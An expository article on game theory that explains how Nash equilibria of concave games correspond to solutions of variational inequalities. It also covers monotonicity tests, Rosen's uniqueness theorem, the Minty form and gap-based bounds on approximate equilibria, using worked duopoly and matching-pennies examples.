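# Variational inequalities and Nash equilibria: monotone games and checking approximate equilibria

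## What is a variational inequality, and when do its solutions coincide with Nash equilibria?

In a game, each player's payoff depends on the strategies that all the players choose. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one per player, from which no player can profit by changing strategy alone. A variational inequality is a condition on a set that has a vector attached to each point. A point solves it if the vector there has no component pointing towards any other point of the set. For a large class of games, the Nash equilibria are exactly the solutions of a variational inequality. Checking that inequality requires only the slopes of the payoffs at the combination being tested, whereas checking the definition of equilibrium directly requires comparing each player's payoff with what every alternative strategy would bring.

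Translating a Nash equilibrium problem into a variational inequality lets game theorists use existence theorems, algorithms and error bounds that analysts and optimisers developed for other purposes. The translation relies on assumptions about payoffs and constraints, and much of the subject concerns which results still hold when one of these assumptions fails.

### Games, equilibria and deviation gains

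In a game with n players, each player i chooses a strategy x_i from a set X_i. Together, these choices form a profile x = (x_1, ..., x_n), and X is the set of all allowed profiles. Unless players share a constraint, such as a joint cap on emissions, X is the product of the sets X_i, so any combination of individually allowed strategies is allowed. Each player i wants to maximize a payoff u_i(x). In simple games, the strategies form a short list, but they can also form a continuum. *Foundations of Variational Inequalities* (Sakos, 2025) gives bids in an auction and production quantities in a market as examples of a continuum.

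Write u_i(y_i; x) for player i's payoff when i switches to y_i and everyone else stays at x. The profile x is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every y_i in X_i,

u_i(x) ≥ u_i(y_i; x).

Computed profiles rarely meet this condition exactly, so the theory also needs a measure of how badly a profile misses. An ε-equilibrium is a profile from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. The total deviation gain adds up, over the players, the most that each could gain by deviating alone:

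the sum over i of the maximum over y_i in X_i of [u_i(y_i; x) − u_i(x)].

No term in this sum is negative, since a player can always keep their current strategy, so the total is zero exactly at the equilibria. If the total is at most ε, the profile is an ε-equilibrium. Conversely, an ε-equilibrium with n players has a total deviation gain of at most nε. The quantity goes back to *Note on non-cooperative convex game* (Nikaidô and Isoda, 1955), so some authors call it the Nikaido–Isoda error. Others call it NashConv.

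Two small games will serve as examples. The Cournot duopoly, after the economist Augustin Cournot's model of 1838, has two firms that sell the same good. Firm i produces a quantity q_i between 0 and 9, and every unit earns a margin, price less unit cost, of 9 − q_1 − q_2. Payoffs are therefore

u_i = q_i(9 − q_1 − q_2).

If the rival produces q_j, firm i's best output is (9 − q_j)/2, and (3, 3) is the only pair in which both firms reply optimally to each other. Each firm earns 9 there. Each would earn 10.125 if both cut output to 2.25, but then either firm could earn more by expanding alone. At (4, 4) the margin is 1 and each firm earns 4. A firm that cut back alone to 2.5, its best reply, would earn 6.25, a gain of 2.25. So (4, 4) is a 2.25-equilibrium, and the two firms' deviation gains total 4.5.

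In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the sides match and loses a point if they differ. No pair of definite choices is stable, because the loser always wants to turn the coin over. Farina (2024), in *Setting and equilibria*, has the same payoffs in the form of a penalty kick, with the goalkeeper as the player who wants to match. Stability returns once players may randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and the payoff becomes an expected payoff. If player i shows heads with probability p_i, then

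u_1 = (2p_1 − 1)(2p_2 − 1) and u_2 = −u_1,

and the only equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2). At (0.6, 0.5) player 1 cannot gain anything, since against a fair coin every strategy earns 0 on average. Player 2 can gain 0.2 by always showing tails. The total deviation gain is 0.2.

Both examples are concave games, the class that Rosen introduced in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965). In a concave game, each player's strategy set is convex (it contains the segment between any two of its points) and compact (it is bounded and includes its edges). Each payoff is continuous, and it is concave in the player's own strategy when the other players' strategies are fixed. The graph of a concave function lies on or below each of its tangents. Requiring concavity only in the player's own strategy makes the class much wider than requiring it in all strategies jointly.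 For example, firm 1's payoff in the duopoly is concave in q_1 but not jointly in q_1 and q_2.

Every finite game belongs to the class once its players may randomise. A player's expected payoff is the average of the payoffs to their actions, weighted by the player's own probabilities, so it is linear in those probabilities and therefore concave. Linearity also shortens the check for equilibrium. Farina points out that testing deviations to single actions is enough, because a profitable mixture must include at least one profitable action.

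### The game operator and the inequality

Suppose now that the payoffs have continuous derivatives. The gradient ∇_i u_i(x) collects the derivatives of player i's payoff with respect to i's own strategy; it points in the direction in which that payoff rises fastest. The game operator F lists all these gradients with the sign reversed:

F_i(x) = −∇_i u_i(x).

For the duopoly this gives F = (2q_1 + q_2 − 9, q_1 + 2q_2 − 9), and for matching pennies F = (2 − 4p_2, 4p_1 − 2). Much of the literature calls F the pseudo-gradient and has players minimise costs, which removes the minus sign from the definition. Cavazzuti, Pappalardo and Passacantando (2002), in *Nash Equilibria, Variational Inequalities and Dynamical Systems*, put the word "gradient" in quotation marks, because each block of F is the derivative of a different function and F need not be the gradient of any single function. In the duopoly,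 F is the gradient of q_1² + q_1q_2 + q_2² − 9q_1 − 9q_2. No such function exists for matching pennies, so its equilibrium can't be found by minimising one.

The variational inequality for F and X is the following problem: find x in X with

F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in X.

The dot stands for the ordinary inner product, which is negative when two vectors form an obtuse angle. The difference y − x is a feasible move away from x, and −F(x) is the list of uphill directions. A solution is therefore a point where −F(x) makes a right or obtuse angle with every feasible move, as *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) describes it. To first order, no player can raise their own payoff by feasibly changing only their own strategy. A joint move may still raise everyone's payoff, as when both firms in the duopoly cut output from 3 to 2.25.

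With one player and an interval of strategies, this reduces to the first-order condition for maximizing the payoff. At an interior solution, the payoff has slope zero. At the left end of the interval the slope may also be negative, since the player cannot move further left, and at the right end it may also be positive. The inequality covers all three cases and extends them to any number of dimensions. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) offers a physical picture, in which the force −F(x) pushes on an object at x inside a container X. The solutions are the positions where the object stays at rest, either because the force is zero or because it presses the object squarely against a wall.

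The duopoly's solution is the interior point (3, 3), where both components of F are zero and the inequality therefore holds for every y. At (4, 4), F = (3, 3), and the test profile y = (3, 3) gives 3·(−1) + 3·(−1) = −6, so (4, 4) is not a solution. For matching pennies, F is zero at (1/2, 1/2), and this is the only solution. If p_2 were above 1/2, player 1's slope would push p_1 to 1, and player 2's slope would then push p_2 to 0, a contradiction. The same argument rules out p_2 below 1/2. If p_2 were 1/2 but p_1 were not, player 2's slope would push p_2 to 0 or 1, which is again a contradiction.

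### The equivalence

Suppose X is a product of convex sets and each player's payoff is differentiable, and concave in that player's own strategy. Then a profile is a Nash equilibrium if and only if it solves the variational inequality. Sakos credits this theorem to Alain Bensoussan's 1974 work. More recent authors usually cite the 2003 textbook by Francisco Facchinei and Jong-Shi Pang, as Tatarenko and Kamgarpour do in *Payoff-Based Approach to Learning Nash Equilibria in Convex Games* (2016). The proof is short, and its two directions use different assumptions.

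**From equilibrium to inequality.** Let x be an equilibrium, y any profile in X, and i any player. Because X is a product, player i may switch to y_i while the others stay at x. Because X_i is convex, player i may also stop anywhere along the way, at x_i + t(y_i − x_i) for t between 0 and 1. Player i's payoff along this segment is highest at t = 0, since x is an equilibrium, and so its slope at t = 0 cannot be positive:

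∇_i u_i(x)·(y_i − x_i) ≤ 0, or equivalently F_i(x)·(y_i − x_i) ≥ 0.

Adding these inequalities over all players gives F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0. This argument does not use concavity, so any equilibrium of a game with differentiable payoffs on a product of convex sets solves the variational inequality.

**From inequality to equilibrium.** Let x solve the inequality, and let player i consider some y_i in X_i. Take as the test profile y the profile x with only player i's part changed to y_i. Every other player's term in F(x)·(y − x) is then zero, which leaves F_i(x)·(y_i − x_i) ≥ 0. Here concavity comes in. A concave payoff lies on or below its tangent at x_i, so

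u_i(y_i; x) ≤ u_i(x) + ∇_i u_i(x)·(y_i − x_i) = u_i(x) − F_i(x)·(y_i − x_i) ≤ u_i(x).

Player i gains nothing by switching. Since i and y_i were arbitrary, x is an equilibrium.

Only the proof that an equilibrium solves the inequality requires X to be a product set. The proof that a solution is an equilibrium uses a test profile that changes one player's strategy, and this profile belongs to X whenever that deviation is open to the player. So under shared constraints, solutions of the inequality are still equilibria, but Cavazzuti and colleagues show that an equilibrium may not solve the inequality.

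In finite games, a player's expected payoff is linear in their own mixed strategy, so the tangent approximation is exact. The gradient lists each action's expected payoff against the other players' mixed strategies, and F_i(x)·(y_i − x_i) equals u_i(x) − u_i(y_i; x). At (0.6, 0.5) in matching pennies, F = (0, 0.4), and player 2's move from 0.5 to 0 gives 0.4·(−0.5) = −0.2, which is the gain of 0.2 found earlier with the sign reversed.

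### What goes wrong without concavity

A solution of the variational inequality need not be a Nash equilibrium, even in a game with one player. Suppose the player chooses x in [−1, 1] and receives u(x) = x². Then F(x) = −2x, and F(0) = 0, so x = 0 solves the variational inequality. But x = 0 is the worst choice, since it earns 0 while either end of the interval earns 1. The ends also solve the inequality, so it doesn't distinguish the best choices from the worst. The inequality uses only the slope of the payoff at x, and that slope can rule out better choices farther away only under some assumption on the payoff's shape, such as concavity.

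With two players, the variational inequality can have solutions even when the game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose both players choose numbers in [−1, 1]. Player 1 wants to be far from player 2 and receives (x_1 − x_2)², while player 2 wants to be close and receives −(x_1 − x_2)². No pair of choices is an equilibrium, because player 2 always moves to player 1's position, and from there player 1 can always move at least a distance of 1 away. Yet F is zero whenever x_1 = x_2, so every such profile solves the variational inequality.

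Points that meet only the first-order conditions go by several names. *Beyond Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2023) distinguishes quasi-Nash equilibria from Nash equilibria and shows that both coincide with the solutions of the inequality when each player's cost is convex in that player's own strategy, which is equivalent to concave payoffs. *Small-Gain Nash* (2025) uses the term first-order Nash equilibrium. It matters which notion a convergence theorem uses, because an algorithm that provably reaches a first-order equilibrium may have stopped at a point like x = 0 above.

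The proof does not require full concavity. Cavazzuti and colleagues prove the result for a broader class, which in terms of payoffs is the class of pseudoconcave functions. A payoff is pseudoconcave if y is no better than x whenever the payoff does not slope upwards at x in the direction of y. A bell curve is pseudoconcave, although it is not concave in its tails. The function x² fails the condition at 0, where its slope is zero but every other point is higher.

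### Existence

So far nothing guarantees that the inequality has a solution. The standard proof of existence constructs a map whose fixed points, the points it sends to themselves, are the solutions. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map from a non-empty compact convex set into itself has a fixed point.

For any point z, let P(z) be the point of X nearest to z, called the projection of z onto X. Because X is closed and convex there is exactly one such point. Projection never moves two points further apart, so it is continuous. Now choose a step size η > 0 and consider the map

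T(x) = P(x − ηF(x)).

In a game, T moves each player a step uphill on their own payoff and then to the nearest allowed strategy. Because X is a product of the players' strategy sets, each player can do this without considering the other players' sets. If F is continuous, then T is too, so by Brouwer's theorem there is a profile x with T(x) = x.

A point p of X is the projection of z exactly when (z − p)·(y − p) ≤ 0 for every y in X. Geometrically, if z lies outside X, the vector from p to z makes a right or obtuse angle with the vector from p to any other point of X. Setting z = x − ηF(x) and p = x gives −ηF(x)·(y − x) ≤ 0, and dividing by −η gives the variational inequality F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0. These steps are reversible, so for any η > 0 the fixed points of T are exactly the solutions.

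A continuous F on a non-empty compact convex set therefore always has a solution, even without concavity. If the payoffs are concave, that solution is also a Nash equilibrium. Gérard Debreu in 1952 and Rosen in 1965 proved existence with less smoothness, assuming that payoffs are continuous but not that they are differentiable. Rosen's proof, which *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) sets out, maps each profile x to the set of profiles y that maximise the sum of the payoffs u_i(y_i; x). It then applies Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps whose values are sets. For finite games, John Nash had already used Brouwer's theorem in 1951 with a different map. In Farina's version, each player adds weight to every action that does better than the current mixture, in proportion to its advantage, and then rescales the weights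 to sum to one.

None of these proofs gives a way to compute a solution. In the duopoly with η = 1, the map T takes (0, 0) to (9, 9), where the margin is far below zero, and takes (9, 9) back to (0, 0). Firms that followed T from either point would alternate between the two forever and never approach (3, 3).

Existence also does not imply uniqueness. Farina describes a game in which two people each either insist on their own plan for the evening or accept the other's. If exactly one insists, that person gets 5 and the other gets 1; otherwise both get 0. The game has three equilibria: either person insists and the other accepts, or each insists with probability 5/6. Its variational inequality therefore has three isolated solutions. Rosen's uniqueness theorem needs a condition on how F changes from one profile to another.

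### Origins, and the case for gradients

Variational inequalities began in mechanics. In 1959 Antonio Signorini posed the problem of an elastic body resting on a rigid, frictionless surface, where the region of contact is unknown, and Gaetano Fichera solved it in 1963. Guido Stampacchia introduced the general form in 1964 for work on partial differential equations. The existence theorem for continuous operators on compact convex sets is usually named after Hartman and Stampacchia, for their 1966 paper *On some non-linear elliptic differential-functional equations*.

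Meanwhile, Rosen was studying games through the gradients of their payoffs. His 1965 paper gives a system of differential equations for the players' strategies out of equilibrium and shows how to find the equilibrium with a gradient method from mathematical programming. Bensoussan's 1974 theorem connected the two lines of work.

Gradients are useful in practice because best responses can be hard to compute. To find one, a player must solve an entire optimisation problem with the other players' strategies held fixed. In the duopoly, the solution is the simple formula (9 − q_j)/2. But a power company that sets the output of many plants for every hour of a year faces a large constrained programme, and a best-response method would solve such a programme for every company in every round. Evaluating F takes only one gradient per player at the current profile. The projection that follows is often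 easy to compute too. For an interval, it replaces any value outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. *Fast Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Monotone Games* (2025) is one of many works that rely on the equivalence in this way, finding an equilibrium by searching for a solution of the inequality.

Players can even estimate F without knowing the formula for their own payoff. In Tatarenko and Kamgarpour's scheme, each player draws a strategy from a normal distribution around a current mean and observes the resulting cost. The player multiplies that cost by the displacement from the mean and divides by the variance. On average, the result is the gradient of a smoothed version of the cost, so the player moves the mean in the opposite direction. Players have no comparable way to estimate a best response, because one observed payoff gives very little information about where the maximum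 is.

Checking a proposed equilibrium x can also take a lot of computation, because finding the total deviation gain requires solving one full maximisation per player. A checker can instead use F and maximise the linear expression F(x)·(x − y) over y. This maximum, called the gap, is an upper bound on the total deviation gain.

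## When is a game monotone, and what follows?

Concave payoffs guarantee that an equilibrium exists, but a concave game may have several equilibria in quite different parts of X. Monotonicity rules this scattering out. It is a condition on how the game operator F changes from one profile to another. F is monotone if

(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≥ 0 for all x and y in X,

and strictly monotone if the left side is positive whenever x and y differ. A game is monotone when its operator is.

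With one player choosing a single number, F is the slope of the payoff with its sign reversed. The condition then means that the slope never rises as x increases, so the payoff is concave. With several players, suppose they all move together at a steady speed along the straight line from y to x. At each moment, each player's payoff changes at some rate due to that player's own movement alone. In a monotone game, the sum of these rates never rises along the way, which is a form of diminishing returns for the players taken together.

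If x and y differ only in player i's strategy, every other player's term in the product is zero, and the condition reduces to the one-player case. Each payoff must therefore be concave in the player's own strategy, so every monotone game is concave. In *Monotone operator methods for Nash equilibria in non-potential games*, Briceño-Arias and Combettes make this point for players who minimise costs. A concave game need not be monotone, because concavity doesn't limit how strongly one player's choice affects another player's slope.

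### The Jacobian test

For smooth payoffs, a matrix calculation can replace the comparison of all pairs of profiles. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of F at x. When each strategy is a single number, the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which F_i changes with x_j. Write d = x − y. Integrating the change in F along the segment from y to x gives

(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) = ∫₀¹ d·J(y + td)d dt.

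F is therefore monotone if and only if d·J(z)d ≥ 0 at every profile z and for every direction d. The condition is necessary because a negative value at some z would make the product negative for two profiles close to z. (If X is flat in some directions, as a set of probability vectors is, the condition applies only to directions that stay within X.) The value of d·Jd depends only on the symmetric part of J, the average of J and its transpose, because each entry above the diagonal appears only in a sum with its mirror image below. The symmetric part must therefore be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalue, at every profile.

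If the symmetric part of F's Jacobian has only positive eigenvalues at every profile, F is strictly monotone. The converse is false. A single player with payoff −x⁴ has F = 4x³, which is strictly monotone although its derivative is zero at x = 0. However, Leon, Sakos and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies*, call a game "strictly monotone" only if it meets this eigenvalue condition.

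The Cournot duopoly has F = (2q_1 + q_2 − 9, q_1 + 2q_2 − 9), so

J = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

at every profile. Its eigenvalues are 3, in the direction (1, 1) where both firms expand, and 1, in the direction (1, −1) where one expands as the other contracts. The game is strictly monotone. Because the payoffs are quadratic, J is constant and one calculation settles the matter. For other payoffs the test covers infinitely many profiles and can be hard even for a computer.

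Now suppose each unit of the rival's output lowers a firm's margin by c instead of 1. The Jacobian is then [[2, c], [c, 2]], with eigenvalues 2 + c and 2 − c, so for positive c the game is monotone only up to c = 2. At c = 3 it has three equilibria. In one, both firms produce 1.8, and in the other two, one firm produces 4.5 and the other produces nothing. Each payoff is as concave in the firm's own output as before, but the effect of the rival's output now outweighs that curvature.

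Cross effects do no harm when they are opposite. For matching pennies, F = (2 − 4p_2, 4p_1 − 2) and

J = [[0, −4], [4, 0]].

This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. Its symmetric part is zero, so the product (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) is zero for every pair of profiles x and y. Matching pennies is therefore monotone but not strictly monotone.

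A game of pure common interest fails the test. Let both players choose a number in [0, 1] and both receive u_1 = u_2 = x_1x_2. One can read x_i as the probability that player i turns up for a joint task that pays each of them 1 if both come. Each payoff is linear in the player's own strategy, so the game is concave. But F = (−x_2, −x_1), and

J = [[0, −1], [−1, 0]]

has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The negative one belongs to the direction (1, 1): the more one player contributes, the more the other gains by contributing. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1) the product is (−1, −1)·(1, 1) = −2. Those two profiles are also the only equilibria. If x_2 is positive, player 1's best reply is 1, to which player 2's best reply is 1. If x_2 is zero, any positive x_1 would make player 2 want to switch to 1.

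### A test that compares payoffs

One can also check monotonicity without derivatives. Hynd (2022), in *Evolution of mixed strategies in monotone games*, gives a sufficient condition which, in terms of payoffs, reads

the sum over i of [u_i(y_i; x) − u_i(x)] + [u_i(x_i; y) − u_i(y)] ≥ 0 for all x and y in X.

The first bracket is what player i gains by moving from x_i to y_i while the others stay at x. The second is the gain from the opposite move while the others stay at y. By the tangent bound from the equivalence proof, the first gain is at most −F_i(x)·(y_i − x_i) and the second is at most −F_i(y)·(x_i − y_i). The sum of these bounds over all players is (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y), so if the gains sum to at least zero, this product is also at least zero.

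In a finite game with mixed strategies, the tangents are exact, so the gains equal the product and the condition is also necessary. Hynd also shows that it's enough to check pairs of profiles in which nobody randomises, because the inequality for mixed profiles is an average of those. So a finite game is monotone exactly when a finite list of inequalities between entries of the payoff tables holds. In the common-interest game, each player gains nothing by moving alone from (0, 0) and loses 1 by moving alone from (1, 1), which gives the total of −2 found above.

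### Families of monotone games

**Zero-sum games between two players.** Let φ be player 1's loss and player 2's gain. The game is concave if φ is convex in x_1 and concave in x_2. The effect of x_2 on player 1's component of F and the effect of x_1 on player 2's are second derivatives of φ with opposite signs, so they cancel in the symmetric part of J. Only each player's own curvature remains, and concavity gives it the sign that monotonicity requires. Hynd's inequality gives the same result without derivatives. Player 1's switch from x_1 to y_1 at x and player 2's switch from y_2 to x_2 at y both lead to (y_1, x_2). The other two deviations both lead to (x_1, y_2). Payoffs sum to zero at every outcome, so the gains from the four deviations also sum to zero.

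Sakos states this result for zero-sum games in general, but it can fail with three or more players. For example, the common-interest game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who has no influence and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. The first two players' part of the Jacobian still has its negative eigenvalue.

**Networks of pairwise zero-sum games.** A game with many players can be monotone if the payoffs sum to zero within each pair. *Accuracy Certificates for Computational Problems with Convex Structure* (Nemirovski, Onn and Rothblum, 2010) describes a model in which every pair of players plays a zero-sum matrix game, and each player uses one mixed strategy in all of their games at once. The block of J that links players i and j is minus the transpose of the block that links j and i, so J is skew-symmetric, as in matching pennies. The model also allows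 each player a private quadratic loss, such as a penalty for switching actions between rounds. These losses add only diagonal blocks to J, and the game stays monotone if the losses are convex.

**Games with a concave potential.** A potential is a single function Φ whose slope in each player's strategy equals the slope of that player's own payoff. Then F = −∇Φ, and J is the matrix of second derivatives of −Φ, which is positive semidefinite everywhere exactly when Φ is concave. The duopoly has a concave potential, since its F is the gradient of a convex quadratic function. The equilibria of such a game are the maximisers of Φ, so Briceño-Arias and Combettes treat finding one as an ordinary convex optimisation problem. Φ must be concave in all strategies jointly, and the common-interest game fails this condition because its potential, x_1x_2, is linear in each variable separately but convex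 along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

**Convex Nash problems.** Nemirovski and colleagues give three conditions that make a game monotone. They state them for costs; for payoffs they become:

1. each player's payoff is concave in that player's own strategy;
2. each player's payoff is convex in the other players' strategies, taken jointly;
3. the sum of all the payoffs is concave in the whole profile.

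For smooth payoffs, a matrix decomposition in *Learning with minimal information in continuous games* (2018) shows why. Twice the symmetric part of J is the sum of three matrices. The first contains minus the second derivatives of each payoff in the player's own strategy, and condition 1 makes it positive semidefinite. The second contains minus the second derivatives of the total payoff, and condition 3 makes it positive semidefinite. The third adds up the second derivatives of each payoff in the other players' strategies, and condition 2 makes it positive semidefinite. Nemirovski and colleagues' own proof needs no second derivatives because it compares the payoffs at two profiles with those at their midpoint.

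Two-player zero-sum games and networks of them meet the three conditions. The duopoly does too, because each firm's profit is linear in the rival's output and total profit (q_1 + q_2)(9 − q_1 − q_2) is concave. But a game can be monotone without meeting the conditions. In the modified duopoly with c = 1.5, the Jacobian has eigenvalues 3.5 and 0.5, so the game is monotone, but total profit is convex in the direction (1, −1). A game with a concave potential can also fail the conditions. If both players receive −(x_1 − x_2)², each payoff is strictly concave in the other player's strategy, which violates condition 2.

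*Online Monotone Games* (2017) similarly shows that neither monotonicity nor "social convexity" implies the other. Social convexity is closely related to conditions 2 and 3, but allows different players' costs to carry different weights in the sum. The paper gives one small game that is monotone but not socially convex, and another, based on a rule for discarding packets in a network, that is socially convex but not monotone.

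These families can be combined because the sum of two monotone operators is monotone. A player's payoff can therefore be the sum of a part from a game with a concave potential and a part from a zero-sum game. Briceño-Arias and Combettes study mixtures of this kind, in which the players have individual penalties as well as a common one, and the whole game need not have a potential. Adding a term that depends only on the other players' strategies to a player's payoff also leaves F unchanged, because the term has no slope in the player's own strategy. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) calls games "zero-sum equivalent" if they differ from a zero-sum game only by such terms. However, Nemirovski and colleagues warn that convex structure is rare in practice, in both games and optimisation.

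### Rosen's uniqueness theorem

Multiplying one player's payoff by a positive constant doesn't change anyone's best replies, so the equilibria stay the same, but the game may no longer be monotone. If player 1 in matching pennies counts winnings in units a tenth as large, the payoff u_1 is multiplied by 10 and the Jacobian becomes [[0, −40], [4, 0]]. Its symmetric part has −18 off the diagonal and eigenvalues 18 and −18, so the rescaled game isn't monotone.

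Rosen allowed for this by giving each player a weight. A game is diagonally strictly concave if there are positive weights r_1, ..., r_n such that

the sum over i of r_i(F_i(x) − F_i(y))·(x_i − y_i) > 0 for all distinct x and y in X.

This property is strict monotonicity of the game in which each payoff u_i is multiplied by its weight r_i. When the weights are equal, it is strict monotonicity of the original game. By Rosen's theorem, a concave game with this property has exactly one equilibrium.

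Existence is already known. For uniqueness, suppose that x and y are two different equilibria. Since X is a product set, the variational inequality holds for each player separately:

F_i(x)·(y_i − x_i) ≥ 0 and F_i(y)·(x_i − y_i) ≥ 0.

Adding the two, multiplying by r_i and summing over the players shows that the sum of r_i(F_i(x) − F_i(y))·(x_i − y_i) is at most zero, which contradicts diagonal strict concavity. The argument never uses the compactness of X. Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016) observe in *Generalising diagonal strict concavity property for uniqueness of Nash equilibrium* that it also works on unbounded strategy sets, provided that some equilibrium exists.

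The usual way to verify Rosen's condition is to multiply row i of J by r_i and check that the symmetric part of the resulting matrix has only positive eigenvalues. *Bandit learning in concave N-person games* (2018) lists several applications that satisfy the condition, among them congestion games in which each player divides a load over parallel links. But Altman and colleagues give a simple game that fails the matrix test for every choice of weights and still has only one equilibrium. Two players submit bids b_1 and b_2 for a divisible good. Each receives a share in proportion to their bid and pays the bid, so that

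u_i = b_i/(b_1 + b_2) − b_i.

At profiles where player 2 bids nothing, the matrix has an eigenvalue of zero or less whatever the weights.

With equal weights, the off-diagonal entries cancel, and both eigenvalues are positive whenever both bids are positive. No equilibrium has a zero bid, because a sole bidder would always gain by bidding less, and if nobody bid, either player could win the whole good with a tiny bid. Rosen's argument, applied to profiles with two positive bids, therefore still proves that there is only one equilibrium, at (1/4, 1/4). For harder versions, in which players value their shares differently, Altman and colleagues extend Rosen's condition by dividing the bids by a chosen function of the whole profile.

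A game can have a unique equilibrium without being strictly monotone. Matching pennies, for example, has exactly one equilibrium, even though the product is zero for every pair of profiles. Strong monotonicity, which implies strict monotonicity, requires the product to be at least a fixed positive multiple of the squared distance between the profiles.

### The Minty form

The variational inequality evaluates F at the unknown solution x. Another version, which goes back to work by George Minty in 1962, evaluates it at the test profile: find x in X with

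F(y)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in X.

The original is called the Stampacchia form and this one the Minty form. Nemirovski and colleagues call their solutions strong and weak, respectively. Geometrically, the Minty form requires that the uphill direction −F(y) never points away from x, at any y. In the duopoly, for example, x = (3, 3) and y = (4, 4) give F(y)·(y − x) = (3, 3)·(1, 1) = 6. In matching pennies this product is zero at every profile, so the uphill direction is always perpendicular to the line towards the equilibrium.

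By Minty's lemma, the two forms have the same solutions when X is convex and F is continuous and monotone. *Learning with Variational Inequalities* (Sakos, 2025) proves each direction separately, which shows where each assumption is used.

**From Stampacchia to Minty.** Let x solve the Stampacchia form. Monotonicity gives (F(y) − F(x))·(y − x) ≥ 0, so

F(y)·(y − x) ≥ F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0.

This step needs neither continuity nor a convex X.

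**From Minty to Stampacchia.** Let x solve the Minty form and take any y in X. For t between 0 and 1, the point y_t = x + t(y − x) belongs to X because X is convex. The Minty inequality at y_t gives F(y_t)·t(y − x) ≥ 0, and dividing by t gives F(y_t)·(y − x) ≥ 0. As t shrinks to zero, y_t approaches x and, by continuity, F(y_t) approaches F(x). Hence F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in X, and the proof does not use monotonicity.

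The common-interest game is not monotone. Both (0, 0) and (1, 1) solve its Stampacchia form, but only (1, 1) solves the Minty form. The Minty product at (1, 1) is y_2(1 − y_1) + y_1(1 − y_2), which is never negative, while at (0, 0) it is −2y_1y_2, which is negative whenever both players contribute. A game can therefore have a Minty solution without being monotone, and some algorithms need only a Minty solution.

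A kink in a payoff can make F discontinuous, and a Minty solution may then fail to solve the Stampacchia form. Suppose a single player chooses x in [−1, 1] and receives −|x|. The best choice is 0, but the payoff has no slope there. F is −1 to the left of 0 and 1 to the right, and suppose we set F(0) = −1. The Stampacchia form then has no solution. Even x = 0 fails, because F(0)·(y − 0) = −y is negative for every positive y. The Minty form still has the solution x = 0. Nemirovski and colleagues work with Minty solutions because their theory covers payoffs that are not differentiable everywhere.

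### Why the equilibria form a convex set

For a fixed test profile y, the Minty condition F(y)·(y − x) ≥ 0 is a linear inequality in x, because F(y) does not depend on x. The profiles in X that satisfy it therefore form a convex set. The Minty solutions are the profiles that satisfy the inequality for every y, so they form an intersection of convex sets, which is convex. When F is continuous and monotone, the Stampacchia solutions are the same set by Minty's lemma, so the equilibria also form a convex set. This argument does not apply directly to the Stampacchia condition, because x also appears inside F there.

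If a monotone game has two equilibria, every profile on the segment between them is also an equilibrium, so the number of equilibria is either one or infinite. This gives a quick way to show that a game is not monotone. In the common-interest game, the midpoint (1/2, 1/2) of the two equilibria gives each player a payoff of 1/4, and either player could raise theirs to 1/2 by switching to 1. The midpoint is therefore not an equilibrium, and the game is not monotone. Rescaling the payoffs would not make it monotone, because the two equilibria would stay the same. The same reasoning applies to the game of two people with rival plans for the evening, which has three isolated equilibria.

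*Bandit Learning in Convex Non-Strictly Monotone Games* (2020) gives an example with many equilibria, in which the operator is F = (x_1 + x_2, x_1 + x_2). The Jacobian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so the game is monotone but not strictly monotone. If both players choose from [−1, 1], the equilibria are the profiles with x_1 + x_2 = 0, which form the segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1).

The players need not be indifferent between these equilibria. The payoffs u_1 = −(x_1 + x_2)²/2 + x_2 and u_2 = −(x_1 + x_2)²/2 + x_1 produce this F, because the last term in each depends only on the other player's action. Along the segment of equilibria, player 1 earns x_2 and player 2 earns −x_2, so they rank the equilibria in exactly opposite order.

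## How does a variational inequality show that a profile is an approximate equilibrium?

A computed profile usually misses the equilibrium by a little, and the variational inequality then fails by a little too. The gap measures by how much:

G(x) = the maximum over y in X of F(x)·(x − y).

The inequality requires F(x)·(x − y) ≤ 0 for every y in X. G(x) is the supremum of F(x)·(x − y) over y in X. Choosing y = x gives zero, so G(x) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when x is a solution. *Merit functions* (Pappalardo, Mastroeni and Passacantando), a survey of such measures, calls G the Auslender gap function. *Expected Variational Inequalities* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) calls x an ε-approximate solution if F(x)·(y − x) ≥ −ε for every y in X, which is equivalent to G(x) ≤ ε.

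In a concave game, the total deviation gain at x is at most G(x). A profile with G(x) ≤ ε is therefore an ε-equilibrium.

### Why the gap bounds the gains

Suppose player i considers switching to y_i. Because the payoff is concave, the tangent bound from the equivalence proof applies:

u_i(y_i; x) − u_i(x) ≤ F_i(x)·(x_i − y_i).

After we take the maximum over y_i on both sides, the left side is the most that player i could gain by deviating alone, and the right side is the maximum of F_i(x)·(x_i − y_i), which is player i's share of the gap. Summing over the players gives the total deviation gain on the left. The shares on the right add up to the maximum over whole profiles, which is G(x), because X is a product set and each y_i can vary independently of the others.

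The proof uses no property of the payoffs except concavity in each player's own strategy. It doesn't need monotonicity, because it never compares F at two profiles. Many works still state the bound only for monotone games. Cai and Zheng (2023), in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games*, do so, but they justify the bound by the convexity of each player's loss in that player's own action. The proof in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* (2020) starts from monotonicity and uses it only to derive that same convexity.

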